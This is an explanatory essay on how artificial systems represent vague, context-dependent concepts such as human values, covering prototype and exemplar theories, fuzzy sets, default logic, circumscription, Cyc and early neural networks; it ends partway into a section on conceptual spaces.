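# How artificial systems represent vague, context-dependent concepts such as human values

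## Concepts without definitions, and what a machine needs to handle them

A concept is whatever lets a person or a system sort cases, draw inferences and act on a category such as "bird" or "cruel". A few concepts have exact definitions that leave no room for argument. For example, a whole number above one is prime if its only divisors are one and itself. Most everyday concepts have no such definition, and value concepts such as harm, fairness and respect are among the hardest to define. People use these words every day with little trouble, even though they hesitate over some cases, disagree about others, and apply the same word differently in a hospital and on a football pitch.

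Researchers have tried since the 1960s to give machines concepts of this kind. They first wrote rules and numerical scales by hand, and later trained programs on examples. The most recent work centres on language models, programs that learn to predict text. The motive is partly practical, since a machine told to avoid harm needs a working concept of harm.

Any such machine raises three questions: whether it can represent the concept at all, whether its representation matches the one people have, and whether that representation guides what the machine does. A representation is an internal state that varies with some feature of the world and that the system can use. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, a program could track cruelty in the stories it processes, but draw the line between cruel and not cruel where few people would, and select its actions by some other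 quantity.

### The classical view, "game" and "bird"

For most of the history of philosophy, having a concept meant having a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes an analysis of a concept C as a list of conditions that are individually necessary (anything that is a C meets each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all is a C). The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is "bachelor", which breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". The same list explains how a child learns the concept (by assembling the parts), how an adult applies it (by checking them one at a time), and what determines which things the word picks out. Smith and Medin (1981) point out that a single summary also covers all birds, so nobody has to store separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet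 canary. The classical view also appealed to programmers because a list of conditions takes little further work to turn into a program.

The best-known argument against the view that every concept has a definition is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found no single feature. Many games are competitive, but patience is played alone. A child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess takes skill and dice games depend on luck, but ring-a-ring-a-roses needs neither. He concluded that games are linked by overlapping similarities, like the resemblances within a family. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represented this pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares an element with its neighbour but no element is common to all.

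A definition of "game" may exist that nobody has found, but past attempts to define concepts give little reason to expect one. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Since these failures don't prove that no definition exists, experiments on ordinary speakers provide useful further evidence.

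The classical view seems more plausible for "bird", since a biologist can say what birds are. If people's concept of a bird were a definition, every bird would be a bird fully and equally. Eleanor Rosch tested whether people treat category members that way in the first experiment of *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members of ten categories, including birds, and asked them to rate how good an example each one was, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). She explained in the instructions that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, whichever breed they might prefer to own. The students found the task sensible, and their ratings agreed closely. When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at .97 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

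Uyeda and Mandler repeated the exercise with 50 raters per category in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (1980). Robin scored 2.16, chicken 4.32 and vulture 4.74. Their bird ratings correlated with Rosch's at only .713, compared with .926 for fruit, so although people in both studies ranked birds, the exact ranking is less stable. People also judge typical examples faster. In a 1973 experiment described in the blog article *Categorization*, Rosch timed people as they judged sentences true or false. Adults took an average of 1,012 milliseconds for sentences like "A robin is a bird" and 1,061 for sentences like "An ostrich is a bird".

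Rosch and Mervis then looked for the source of these judgments. They took 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and had 400 students list attributes, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute earned one point for every category member that had it, and an item's family-resemblance score was the total for all its attributes. In four of the categories, exactly one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. The shared attribute often could not serve as a definition, since "you eat it" is true of bread as well as fruit. Yet the scores correlated closely with typicality ratings, with rank correlations between .84 and .94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a common essence exists because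 the word "vehicle" makes them think of cars and trucks, which do share a great deal.

These ratings show that people have a good deal of information about a category that no definition contains, and that they use it when they judge. The ratings cannot show that a concept lacks a definition. Educated adults also say that 400 is a "better" even number than 798, although evenness has a perfect definition and both numbers meet it. Typicality is therefore compatible with the classical view, though that view gives no reason to expect it.

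### Prototypes and exemplars

Prototype theory makes that extra information the core of the concept. It holds that a person stores a summary of the features that members tend to have, some of which matter more than others, and classifies a new item as a member if it has enough of them. No single feature is required. A robin easily qualifies as a bird because it has nearly every feature in the summary (feathers, wings, song, small size, flight), while a penguin can't fly but still has enough of the features to qualify. Typical items take less time to classify because they clearly match the summary.

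In exemplar theory, a concept consists of remembered cases rather than a summary of them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store the individual cases they have met and compare new ones with those. In a common later version, the chance that a person calls something a bird equals its total similarity to stored birds divided by its total similarity to the stored cases from all the categories being considered. Someone who remembers other penguins can therefore easily classify a penguin as a bird, however much it differs from the average bird. The drawbacks are that storing cases takes memory and that the concept shifts with recent experience. People's concepts do seem to shift this way. L. R. Novick reported in 2003 that ratings of the aeroplane as a typical vehicle rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were back to normal about four and a half months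 later.

Both theories rest on similarity, and people sometimes overrule similarity. If a surgeon alters a dog until it looks like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. They seem to reason from a rough theory of what makes an animal the kind it is. Combined concepts cause trouble as well. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though they don't expect this of a typical pet or a typical fish. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how researchers moved from debating whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories to gradually accepting all three. People building a machine to handle concepts may therefore have no single mechanism to copy.

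### Four things that "vague" can mean

People call a word like "fair" vague for different reasons, which need different remedies. They may mean that some cases are more typical than others, that some cases are borderline, that the meaning depends on context, or that people disagree about what the word should cover.

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. It differs from graded membership, the degree to which something belongs to the category at all, which researchers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. A vulture, for example, is a poor example of a bird but still fully a bird. Rosch's rating scale mixed the two, since a 7 could mean either "fits very poorly" or "is not a member at all". She ran a further experiment to check whether her later results came from students who thought the poor examples were not members.

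A case is borderline when it is unclear whether a concept applies to it. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered again in another session. They agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed with each other about bookends and changed their own answers between sessions. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

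Psychologists disagree about how typicality and membership relate. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that they must reflect different mental processes, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin but both are equally birds. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that one underlying quantity can produce both. If x is an item's similarity to the prototype, membership can be modelled as eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which levels off at 0 and 1, and typicality as eˣ, which keeps rising. With invented values of x = 4 for a penguin and x = 6 for a robin, their degrees of membership are nearly the same (0.98 and 0.998), while their typicality differs widely (about 55 and 403).

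Hampton supports the reply with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. For 482 items in 17 categories, he plotted the share of people who said the item belonged to its category against the item's typicality rating. The points lie close to an S-shaped curve, but not exactly on it. In an earlier paper, *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, he traced some of the deviations to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to membership. The single-quantity account is therefore a good approximation, at least for concrete nouns.

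Borderline cases also give rise to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A man one metre tall is not tall. If a man is not tall, another man a tenth of a millimetre taller is not tall either. Ten thousand such steps lead to the conclusion that a man of two metres is not tall, and the same argument in reverse, starting from a tall man, implies that every man is tall. These conclusions are absurd, even though each step seems true. A sharp cut-off would block the argument, but no one can say where it lies or why it should lie there. One response is to treat truth as a matter of degree, as in the fuzzy logic that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, so that each step is very slightly false. Hampton's smooth curve has the same shape, though he does not claim to have solved the paradox.

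Context-dependence is a separate property. A word is context-dependent when whether it applies depends on the situation, the speaker or the comparison being made. A tall five-year-old is shorter than a short adult, and Hampton adds that a violent hamster may do less damage than a friendly pit bull. Similarly, a staircase can be safe for an adult and unsafe for a toddler, and a speed that is safe on a dry road is dangerous on ice. Supplying the missing context often removes the uncertainty completely, but it never does so for a true borderline case. Even when the comparison is limited to adult men in one town, some of them will still be neither tall nor not tall.

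The remaining cases are disputes about what a concept ought to cover. Suppose two sisters are dividing an inheritance. One nursed their parents for ten years and thinks it fair that she should get more, while the other thinks that fair means equal. Both know all the facts and the context, and neither is unsure. Philosophers call concepts of this sort essentially contested. McCloskey and Glucksberg's method suggests a way to tell such a dispute from a borderline case, which is to ask everyone the same question twice. People contradict themselves about whether bookends are furniture, but each sister will give the same answer about the inheritance next month. Giving each side its own word doesn't resolve the dispute either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers doing this for moral goodness, with "good1" for those who judge acts by duties and "good2" for those who judge by consequences.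 The new words hide a real disagreement without resolving it.

"Respectful" has all four features. Letting someone finish a sentence is a typical example, while returning a borrowed ladder on time also counts but comes to mind less readily. Calling a new doctor by her first name is borderline, and many people would judge it differently on different days. Silence is respectful at a funeral but disrespectful in reply to a neighbour's "good morning". Families have stable disagreements about whether a grown child respects a parent by deferring to him or by telling him plainly that he is wrong. If a machine rates an act as respectful to degree 0.5, the figure could mean that everyone wavers, that half the population confidently says yes and the other half confidently says no, or that the machine wasn't told where the act took place.

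Many value words describe as well as evaluate. Calling a prison guard cruel condemns his conduct and also reports something about it, roughly that he makes others suffer and enjoys it or does not care. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick, and words like "wrong" and "good", which describe almost nothing, thin. They disagree about whether the description in a thick word can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, a machine could learn the description and its makers could add the evaluation afterwards. Those who think it cannot point out how little cruel acts have in common (starving a dog, hiding a soldier's letters from his mother, a certain kind of joke) until one sees what is bad about them. They doubt that anyone who failed to see this could apply the word to a new case. However, an anthropologist can learn to predict what a community will call blasphemous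 without sharing its horror. This example matters for machines because it distinguishes knowing how people use a value word from acting on the value.

### What a system would have to do

Taken together, the experiments and puzzles suggest what a machine would need if it is to handle such concepts roughly as people do:

- It has to combine many weak cues, because hardly any attribute is common to a whole category and the evidence has to add up.
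- It has to grade, so that a clear case, a poor example and a borderline case do not all come out as the same "yes".
- It has to adjust to context. The standard for "tall" or "safe" must move with the comparison.
- It has to learn from examples, since nobody can hand it the definition. People acquire most of their thousands of categories without any deliberate instruction.
- It has to extend what it has learned to new cases. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* gives the standard difficulty: a program that has learned that robins, swallows and ducks are birds may fail on a peacock.
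- The result has to guide action. A machine that can label cruelty perfectly, and whose choices do not depend on the label, is of little help to the victim.

A system might do several of these things without containing anything identifiable as the concept. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that may reasonably be described as thinking it good to bring the queen out early, even though nothing in its program has that content. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a representation, and researchers who want to find one have to look inside the system.

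### Networks, embeddings, data and architecture

Most of these machines are neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers using many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, a single unit could score messages for respectfulness, with weights of +1 for a thank-you, +0.5 for a polite title and −3 for an insult. A message with a thank-you and a title sums to 1.5, which the S-shaped function from Hampton's argument turns into a score of 0.82. Adding an insult lowers the sum to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. Even this one unit combines weak cues and gives a graded answer. Real networks stack units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and large ones have billions of weights.

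The program sets those weights itself. It starts with random ones, processes an example, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, repeating this an enormous number of times. The examples are called the training data, and here they might be ten thousand messages that people have marked as respectful or not. The quantity that the process improves is called the training objective. For the message scorer, it might be agreement with the marks. For a language model, it is at first accuracy in predicting the next word, which is not defined in terms of respect or any other value.

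A neural network represents a word, a sentence or an object as an embedding, a list of numbers that act like map coordinates, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Things that the network treats alike lie close together. Psychologists made similar maps of human judgment long before. Rosch and Mervis report a study in which people rated the similarity of every pair of items in a category, and a statistical procedure placed similar items near each other in a space. The items with the highest family-resemblance scores ended up nearest the centre, with rank correlations between .89 and .95. Distance from the centre of such a space can therefore measure how typical an item is, which is one reason embeddings look promising for concepts that have no definition.

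The architecture is the system's design: its parts, how they connect, and what computations they can perform. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. The message scorer above adds up words without regard to their order, so it must give "the nurse insulted the patient" and "the patient insulted the nurse" the same score, however many examples it trains on. A design that accounted for word order would remove that limit, but it would not make the training data more representative if all ten thousand messages came from one office with unusual manners.

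Some researchers think architecture is the main obstacle to building machines with human-like value concepts, because a system with the wrong design cannot form certain distinctions no matter what examples it is trained on. Others think the main obstacle is the training data. They argue that any reasonably flexible network will learn the distinctions in its examples but cannot learn others. Comparing existing systems rarely settles the question, because newer systems tend to differ from older ones in design, data and training objective at once.

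## Concepts written by hand, 1965 to 1990

Researchers first gave machines vague concepts by writing them as numbers or sentences of logic, which the programs then used in their calculations. A plain definition cannot record that something is a poor example of a concept, that a rule has exceptions, or that a word's meaning depends on context, so researchers invented formats that could. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets recorded the degree to which something belongs to a category. Raymond Reiter and John McCarthy extended logic to cover what is normally true. Cyc, the largest project of this kind, also separated what is true in one context from what is true in another.

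### Fuzzy sets

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, began with classes that have no sharp boundaries. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but starfish and bacteria are doubtful cases, and an ordinary set must either include or exclude each one. A fuzzy set instead has a membership function, which gives every object a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a grade of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500.

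A grade is not a probability. If a coin under a cup has a 0.5 chance of showing heads, we can lift the cup to find out. We can't find out in this way whether 10 is much greater than 1, because we already have all the facts about 10.

Zadeh also defined how grades combine. "Not" subtracts a grade from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two grades, and "or" takes the larger. Suppose a flat is cheap to degree 0.7 and quiet to degree 0.4. It is then cheap and quiet to degree 0.4, cheap or quiet to degree 0.7, and not quiet to degree 0.6. Zadeh compared the grades to the mesh sizes of sieves. Two sieves, one above the other, let through only what passes the finer mesh, while two side by side let through whatever passes the coarser one. Many laws of ordinary logic still hold under these rules, but not the law that everything either has a property or lacks it. A man who is tall to degree 0.5 is "tall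 or not tall" only to degree 0.5.

Zadeh suggested using two cut-offs, for example 0.8 and 0.3, to turn grades of membership into verdicts. Objects at or above the upper cut-off count as members, objects at or below the lower one count as non-members, and the rest are undecided. This makes room for borderline cases, but it replaces one arbitrary boundary with two, and the sorites paradox can be raised against both.

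Zadeh later studied hedges, words such as "very" and "quite" that tighten or loosen a concept. The usual version squares the grade for "very" and takes its square root for "quite", so a man who is tall to degree 0.8 is very tall to degree 0.64 and quite tall to degree 0.89. A man who is fully tall is also fully very tall, since 1 squared is 1. Critics object that narrowing a database search from "tall" to "very tall" then removes none of the full members. Zadeh defended this by arguing that "very square" means no more than "square". *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (Lewis and Lawry, 2014) reports the more basic complaint that squaring has roughly the right effect, but nobody derived it from what "very" means.

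All this arithmetic depends on the grades put into it. Zadeh described his own as "precise, albeit subjective", and they vary even within his paper. A few pages after the list above, he treats "much greater than" as a relation between two numbers, so that the standard can change with the comparison. Here 100 is much greater than 10 to degree 0.7, and 10 is much greater than 5 to degree 0. But 100 is much greater than 1 to degree 1, where the earlier list has 0.95, and it is hard to say what would make either figure wrong.

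Lewis and Lawry describe two ways to interpret the numbers. One treats a grade as similarity to a prototype. The other, which they adopt, treats it as uncertainty about where a hidden cut-off lies. If a speaker thinks the cut-off for "tall" is equally likely to be 176, 178, 180, 182 or 184 centimetres, a man of 181 centimetres exceeds three of the five, so he is tall to degree 0.6. This also gives "very" a clear role, since the cut-off for "very tall" must be at least as strict as the cut-off for "tall". But someone still has to supply the speaker's uncertainty, and a word like "cruel" has no agreed scale like centimetres on which to place the cut-offs.

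Engineers can often manage without a theory of the grades. In 1980, Zadeh pointed to applications ranging from industrial process control to medical diagnosis. Someone designing a heating controller can adjust the grades for "warm" until the people in the room stop complaining. The designer of a program that judges fairness has no such test, except perhaps people's judgments of fairness, and people disagree about those.

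### The pet fish problem

The minimum rule for "and" fails for the concept "pet fish". A guppy is a middling example of a pet, since people think first of dogs and cats, and a middling example of a fish, since they think first of trout or cod. Yet it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose a guppy is a pet to degree 0.5, a fish to degree 0.6 and a pet fish to degree 0.95. The minimum rule gives only 0.5 for "pet fish". Multiplying the two grades gives 0.3, averaging them gives 0.55, and taking the larger gives 0.6, so these alternatives also fall well short of 0.95.

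Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith based this objection on their own intuitions in 1981, then tested it on other people in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*. They showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20 people, who rated them on a ten-point scale. One group rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective such as "brown", another did the same for a noun such as "apple", and the third did so for the combination, such as "brown apple".

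The minimum rule was furthest off when the adjective made something a less typical example of the noun, as "brown" does for "apple". Such pictures scored 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The rule predicts 3.54 for the combination, which is too low by almost half the scale. The rule also failed when the adjective fit the noun, as in "red apple", where the corresponding scores were 8.50, 7.81 and 8.87. Taking the larger score instead would come close for red apples but not for brown ones, and fuzzy set theory already uses the maximum for "or".

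A defender of Zadeh can reply that these ratings measure typicality, whereas Zadeh's grades measure membership. A brown apple is fully brown and fully an apple, so the minimum rule correctly gives it a grade of 1 as a brown apple. This reply defends the rule for such cases, but anyone who makes it gives up the idea that fuzzy sets could supply the mathematics of prototype theory, which is the idea Smith and Osherson disputed.

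In 1988, psychologists proposed a different repair, which modifies the prototype's list of features instead of a finished grade. Adding "brown" to "apple" changes the colour in the apple prototype to brown and gives colour more weight, but leaves the shape and stalk unchanged. A brown apple then matches the new prototype very well. This method handles many adjective-noun pairs, but it needs the list of features, which can't be recovered from a single number between 0 and 1.

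In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore restate the general argument that concepts cannot be prototypes. They argue that people can form endless new concepts out of old ones, so concepts must combine by rule, and prototypes do not. The replies they answer had described the cases where prototypes fail to combine as relatively exotic. Brown apples are an ordinary case, but they are also the kind that the 1988 repair handles best. Hampton judges that fuzzy logic has proved of little value as an account of how people reason with vague concepts.

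### Rules with exceptions

A membership grade cannot express a rule with exceptions. People accept that birds fly, even though ostriches don't. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, turned this into a public challenge in 1982. *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy's draft response from the same year, reports that Minsky thought logic unsuitable for common sense and gave the example that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions someone might think of. The rule cannot list every exception, because there are always more, such as birds with broken wings, birds in small cages and birds covered in oil. McCarthy had already named this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*.

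Ordinary logic cannot help, because in it a proof stays valid however many facts one adds. People reason differently. When they hear that Polly is a bird, they assume that she flies, and when they hear that she is a penguin, they take it back. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for conclusions of this kind, which later observations may overturn. Its rule for birds is

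BIRD(x) : M FLIES(x) / FLIES(x)

where M means "it is consistent to assume that". In words, if one believes that x is a bird, and nothing else one believes rules out that x flies, then one may believe that x flies. The exceptions need not appear in the rule. A separate fact that penguins don't fly is enough to block it for Polly.

A fact about most members of a group does not always justify a default rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, contrast "most birds fly" with "most voters prefer Carter". People who learn that Maureen is a voter do not assume that she prefers Carter. Reiter and Criscuolo test for this difference by replacing "most" with "typically", which sounds right for the birds and odd for the voters. Default rules therefore describe the normal case, which is part of what Rosch's subjects had in mind when they ranked robins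 above ostriches as examples of birds.

Two defaults can conflict when they apply to the same person. Suppose that university students are typically adults, that adults are typically employed, and that university students are typically not employed. Maureen is a university student, so a program concludes from the first rule that she is an adult. The other two rules now both apply to her, but a program can use a default only if its conclusion doesn't contradict what the program has already concluded. Whichever rule it uses first therefore blocks the other, and it may conclude either that Maureen is employed or that she is not. Under Reiter's logic, both results are "extensions", sets of beliefs that one may reasonably hold, although a sensible person would reject the one in which Maureen has a job.

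Reiter and Criscuolo collected several patterns of this sort:

| What is known | Defaults and facts that apply | What the rules give | What people would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped out of high school | Dropouts are typically adults; adults are typically employed | He is employed | Nothing about a job |
| John is 21 | All 21-year-olds are adults; adults are typically married | He is married | Nothing about marriage |
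| Maureen is a university student | Students are typically adults; adults are typically employed; students typically are not | Either answer | She is not employed |
| Someone is Québécois | All Québécois are Canadians; Canadians are typically native English speakers; Québécois typically are not | Either answer | Not a native English speaker |
| John is a Quaker and a Republican | Quakers are typically pacifists; Republicans typically are not | Either answer | Nothing about pacifism |

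Their general remedy is to put the exception back into the broader rule. The program may now conclude that an adult is employed only if it can consistently assume that the adult is employed and is not a university student. That removes the unwanted belief set for Maureen. But the rule about adults now has to mention students, and later dropouts, pensioners, prisoners and parents at home with small children, which are the exceptions that default logic was meant to keep out of the rules.

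The work also grows faster than the number of rules. Ten defaults form 45 pairs that might clash, and a thousand form 499,500. Most pairs are harmless, but an author who adds a rule must check which ones are. The repaired rules are also harder to handle mathematically, because some collections of them allow no acceptable set of beliefs. Reiter had earlier claimed that all naturally occurring defaults have the simple form of the bird rule, but he and Criscuolo withdrew that claim.

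Later logics reduced the work by automatically giving priority to the rule about the narrower class. This settles the Québécois case, since every Québécois is a Canadian, but not the case of John the Quaker, because neither of his groups contains the other. Many moral conflicts look more like John's case. People should normally keep promises and warn others of danger, but a nurse may have promised a patient not to mention an infection that threatens the patient's flatmate. Default logic produces a belief set for each duty and cannot weigh the duties against each other.

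### Abnormality and the frame problem

McCarthy's answer to Minsky was a single extra predicate, "abnormal", together with the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the axioms allow. He called the method circumscription. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, works out the birds in axioms that amount to the following:

1. A thing does not fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
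2. Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. A bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
4. Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
5. An ostrich does not fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 3.

Tweety is a canary and therefore a bird. Axiom 2 makes her abnormal in aspect 1, so axiom 1 does not imply that she can't fly. No axiom makes her abnormal in aspect 2, so we assume she is normal in it, and axiom 3 then implies that she flies. Joe is an ostrich, so axiom 4 stops axiom 3 from applying to him, and axiom 5 implies that he can't fly. Because the aspects are separate, being abnormal in one does not make a bird abnormal in the others. A program should still expect an ostrich to have feathers, even though it is abnormal with respect to flying.

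McCarthy acknowledges that the method needs two more axioms for each further kind of bird that cannot fly. Whoever writes the axioms must also specify which facts the program may adjust while it reduces abnormality. If it may adjust which things are ostriches, penguins, canaries and birds, it can eliminate abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. In another version, McCarthy told the program that canaries normally fly and that Tweety is a canary, but left out that canaries are birds. The program could not determine whether Tweety flies, because the axioms gave no abnormality priority over another. McCarthy proposed ranking the aspects of abnormality by priority, but had no general method for choosing the ranks. He also notes that circumscription doesn't weigh evidence and suits only snap decisions.

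McCarthy applied the same device to the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Anyone who moves a red block expects it to stay red. A program that reasons only from its axioms cannot conclude this unless an axiom says so, and it needs another axiom saying that painting a block leaves it where it was. With 100 kinds of action and 50 properties, an author might have to write nearly 5,000 of these axioms. McCarthy replaced them with one default for each property, so that an object keeps its location and its colour unless something is abnormal. Moving a block makes its location abnormal in this sense, and painting it makes its colour abnormal.

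McCarthy needed exceptions again when he described the moves themselves. A move fails if something is standing on the block, if the destination is occupied, if the block is too heavy, or if someone tries to put the block on top of itself. A speck of dust should not count as occupying a place, so he introduced a class of trivial objects and a default that objects are not trivial.

Critics found a deeper fault in 1986 with a puzzle now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits for a moment and fires it at a man. People conclude that the man dies. This outcome involves one abnormality, because he does not stay alive as he normally would. The axioms also permit an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. That outcome involves one abnormality too, so a program that only minimizes abnormalities cannot rule it out. Researchers had to add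 further principles about causes to get the right answer.

### Cyc

These logics worked on a handful of sentences at a time. Douglas Lenat thought that common sense would appear only when a program contained millions, and in 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff entered the kind of knowledge that encyclopedias omit because every reader has it, for example that people who die stay dead, or that a glass of water must be upright to stay full. They wrote most of it as defaults. Lenat expected that after about a decade the system would contain enough knowledge to read texts and learn the rest by itself.

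Contradictions were unavoidable in a collection of this size, so Lenat's colleague R. V. Guha developed microtheories to isolate them. A microtheory is a group of statements that share a setting or a set of assumptions. For example, "There are no vampires" belongs in the microtheory of the real world, and "Dracula is a vampire" belongs in the microtheory of a novel. Each microtheory should be internally consistent, but it may contradict others, and a narrow one can inherit statements from a broader one. Microtheories make context-dependence explicit. Leaving a restaurant without tipping could be rude in a microtheory of American customs and polite in one of Japanese customs. However, someone has to write both microtheories, and the program has to work out which one applies to a particular dinner.

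Cyc also ran into Zadeh's difficulty with numbers. Its early versions attached a numerical certainty to each statement. Around 1990, Lenat and Guha reported replacing these numbers with a few labels, such as "true by default", because numbers entered by different people on different days implied comparisons that nobody had intended.

Lenat wrote in 1995 that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms about roughly 100,000 concepts, or around 40 axioms per person per working day. In a critical history of the project from 2025, Yuxi Liu estimates that it eventually produced about 30 million assertions, took about 2,000 person-years and cost about 200 million dollars.

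Cyc never reached the point where it would take over its own learning. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells a story that illustrates the kind of gap that remained in the early system. Cyc was processing a passage about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had an axiom that people contain no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single object while he shaved, so it returned a query about whether he was still a person during that time. A programmer can fix this by adding an axiom, but nobody would have thought to write it beforehand.

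Cyc's company, Cycorp, sold systems to businesses and government agencies. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models would be more trustworthy if developers combined them with a system like Cyc, whose conclusions people can trace step by step. Everything in this tradition shares that advantage. A reader can, for example, find the axiom about ostriches and change it.

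Cyc had a notation for defaults and contexts, and fuzzy sets had long offered one for degrees. Researchers lacked enough content to express in these notations, and content is harder to supply for values than for birds. Two people will enter much the same facts about ostriches, but they may disagree about what respect requires. The program's entry for respect will then reflect the view of whoever wrote it.

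## Concepts learned by neural networks, 1986 to 2006

A neural network learns a concept such as "respect" by adjusting its numerical weights to fit examples that people have already judged, so nobody has to write an entry for the concept. The people who judge the examples have much of the influence that Cyc's staff had, but they only have to say which acts are respectful, which is easier than saying why.

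### What one unit can learn

Suppose a single unit rates how cruel an act is from four yes-or-no cues. It starts at −3, adds 3 if the act causes pain, 1 if the victim can't escape and 2 if the agent enjoys it, and subtracts 4 if the victim agreed to it. The S-shaped logistic function from Hampton's argument, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), then turns the total x into a degree of cruelty.

| Act | Cues present | Total | Degree of cruelty |
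|---|---|---|---|
| Tormenting a caged dog for fun | Pain, no escape, enjoyment | 3 | 0.95 |
| Vaccinating a struggling toddler | Pain, no escape | 1 | 0.73 |
| Slapping someone in a quarrel | Pain | 0 | 0.50 |
| Drilling a willing patient's tooth | Pain, agreement | −4 | 0.02 |

Most people would reject the rating for the toddler. If the target for that case in the training data is 0, the unit's error is 0.73. The learning rule multiplies the error by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result, 0.37, from the starting number and from the weight of each cue present. The toddler's score falls to 0.48. The dog's score also falls, from 0.95 to 0.87, because the two cases share cues. When the dog next comes up, with a target of 1, the rule raises the weights of all three of its cues, including enjoyment. After many rounds, enjoyment has a much larger share of the total weight because it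 distinguishes the dog from the toddler, although nobody specified that enjoyment matters.

A single unit must count each cue in the same direction in every context, however long it trains. Silence is respectful at a funeral and disrespectful in reply to a neighbour's greeting, while speaking is the reverse. Let b be the unit's starting number, s the weight for silence and f the weight for being at a funeral. The unit should score respectful behaviour above 0.5, which requires a positive total, and disrespectful behaviour below 0.5, which requires a negative one. Answering the neighbour is respectful, so b must be positive, and so is silence at the funeral, so s + f + b must be positive. Together these make s + f + 2b positive. But ignoring the neighbour and chatting through the funeral are disrespectful, so s + b and f + b must be negative. Their sum, s + f + 2b, would then also be negative,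 so no values of b, s and f can meet all four conditions.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in 1969. Adding a layer of hidden units between the cues and the answer removes this particular limit. One hidden unit can respond only to silence at a funeral and another only to speech elsewhere, and the final unit adds their outputs. Hidden units were difficult to train because the examples include the right answer but not what the hidden units should do. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train them. This method starts from the error in the answer and calculates backwards, through the weights, how much each hidden unit contributed to it.

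### Concepts as patterns and as regions

In 1986, Hinton used backpropagation to train a network on the relationships in two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 24 members in all. The network learned to complete facts about who was whose father, aunt or wife, and it encoded each person in only six hidden units. Some of these units came to reflect a person's generation, nationality or branch of the family, though none of these appeared in the training data. The network could then complete most of the few facts that Hinton had left out of training.

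The network uses a distributed representation, in which each person corresponds to a pattern across all six units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many people. If each of six on-off units stood for one person, they could encode only six people, but patterns across them could distinguish 64. Similar people also get similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to others. The drawback is that nobody can find a single unit that stands for a particular person, such as Aunt Jennifer.

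Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. That part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change how the concept affects the network's output. A unit that responded to cruel acts but could be deleted without changing any answer would meet only the first condition. Freiesleben reviews later research on trained networks and concludes that they probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, but that the evidence that single units represent these concepts is weak.

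Peter Gärdenfors described the geometry of such patterns in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). In his theory, each dimension is a quality that people can compare, such as weight or colour, and each object is a point. He treated a natural concept as a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member. The simplest way to get such regions is to give each concept a prototype and assign every object to the nearest prototype.

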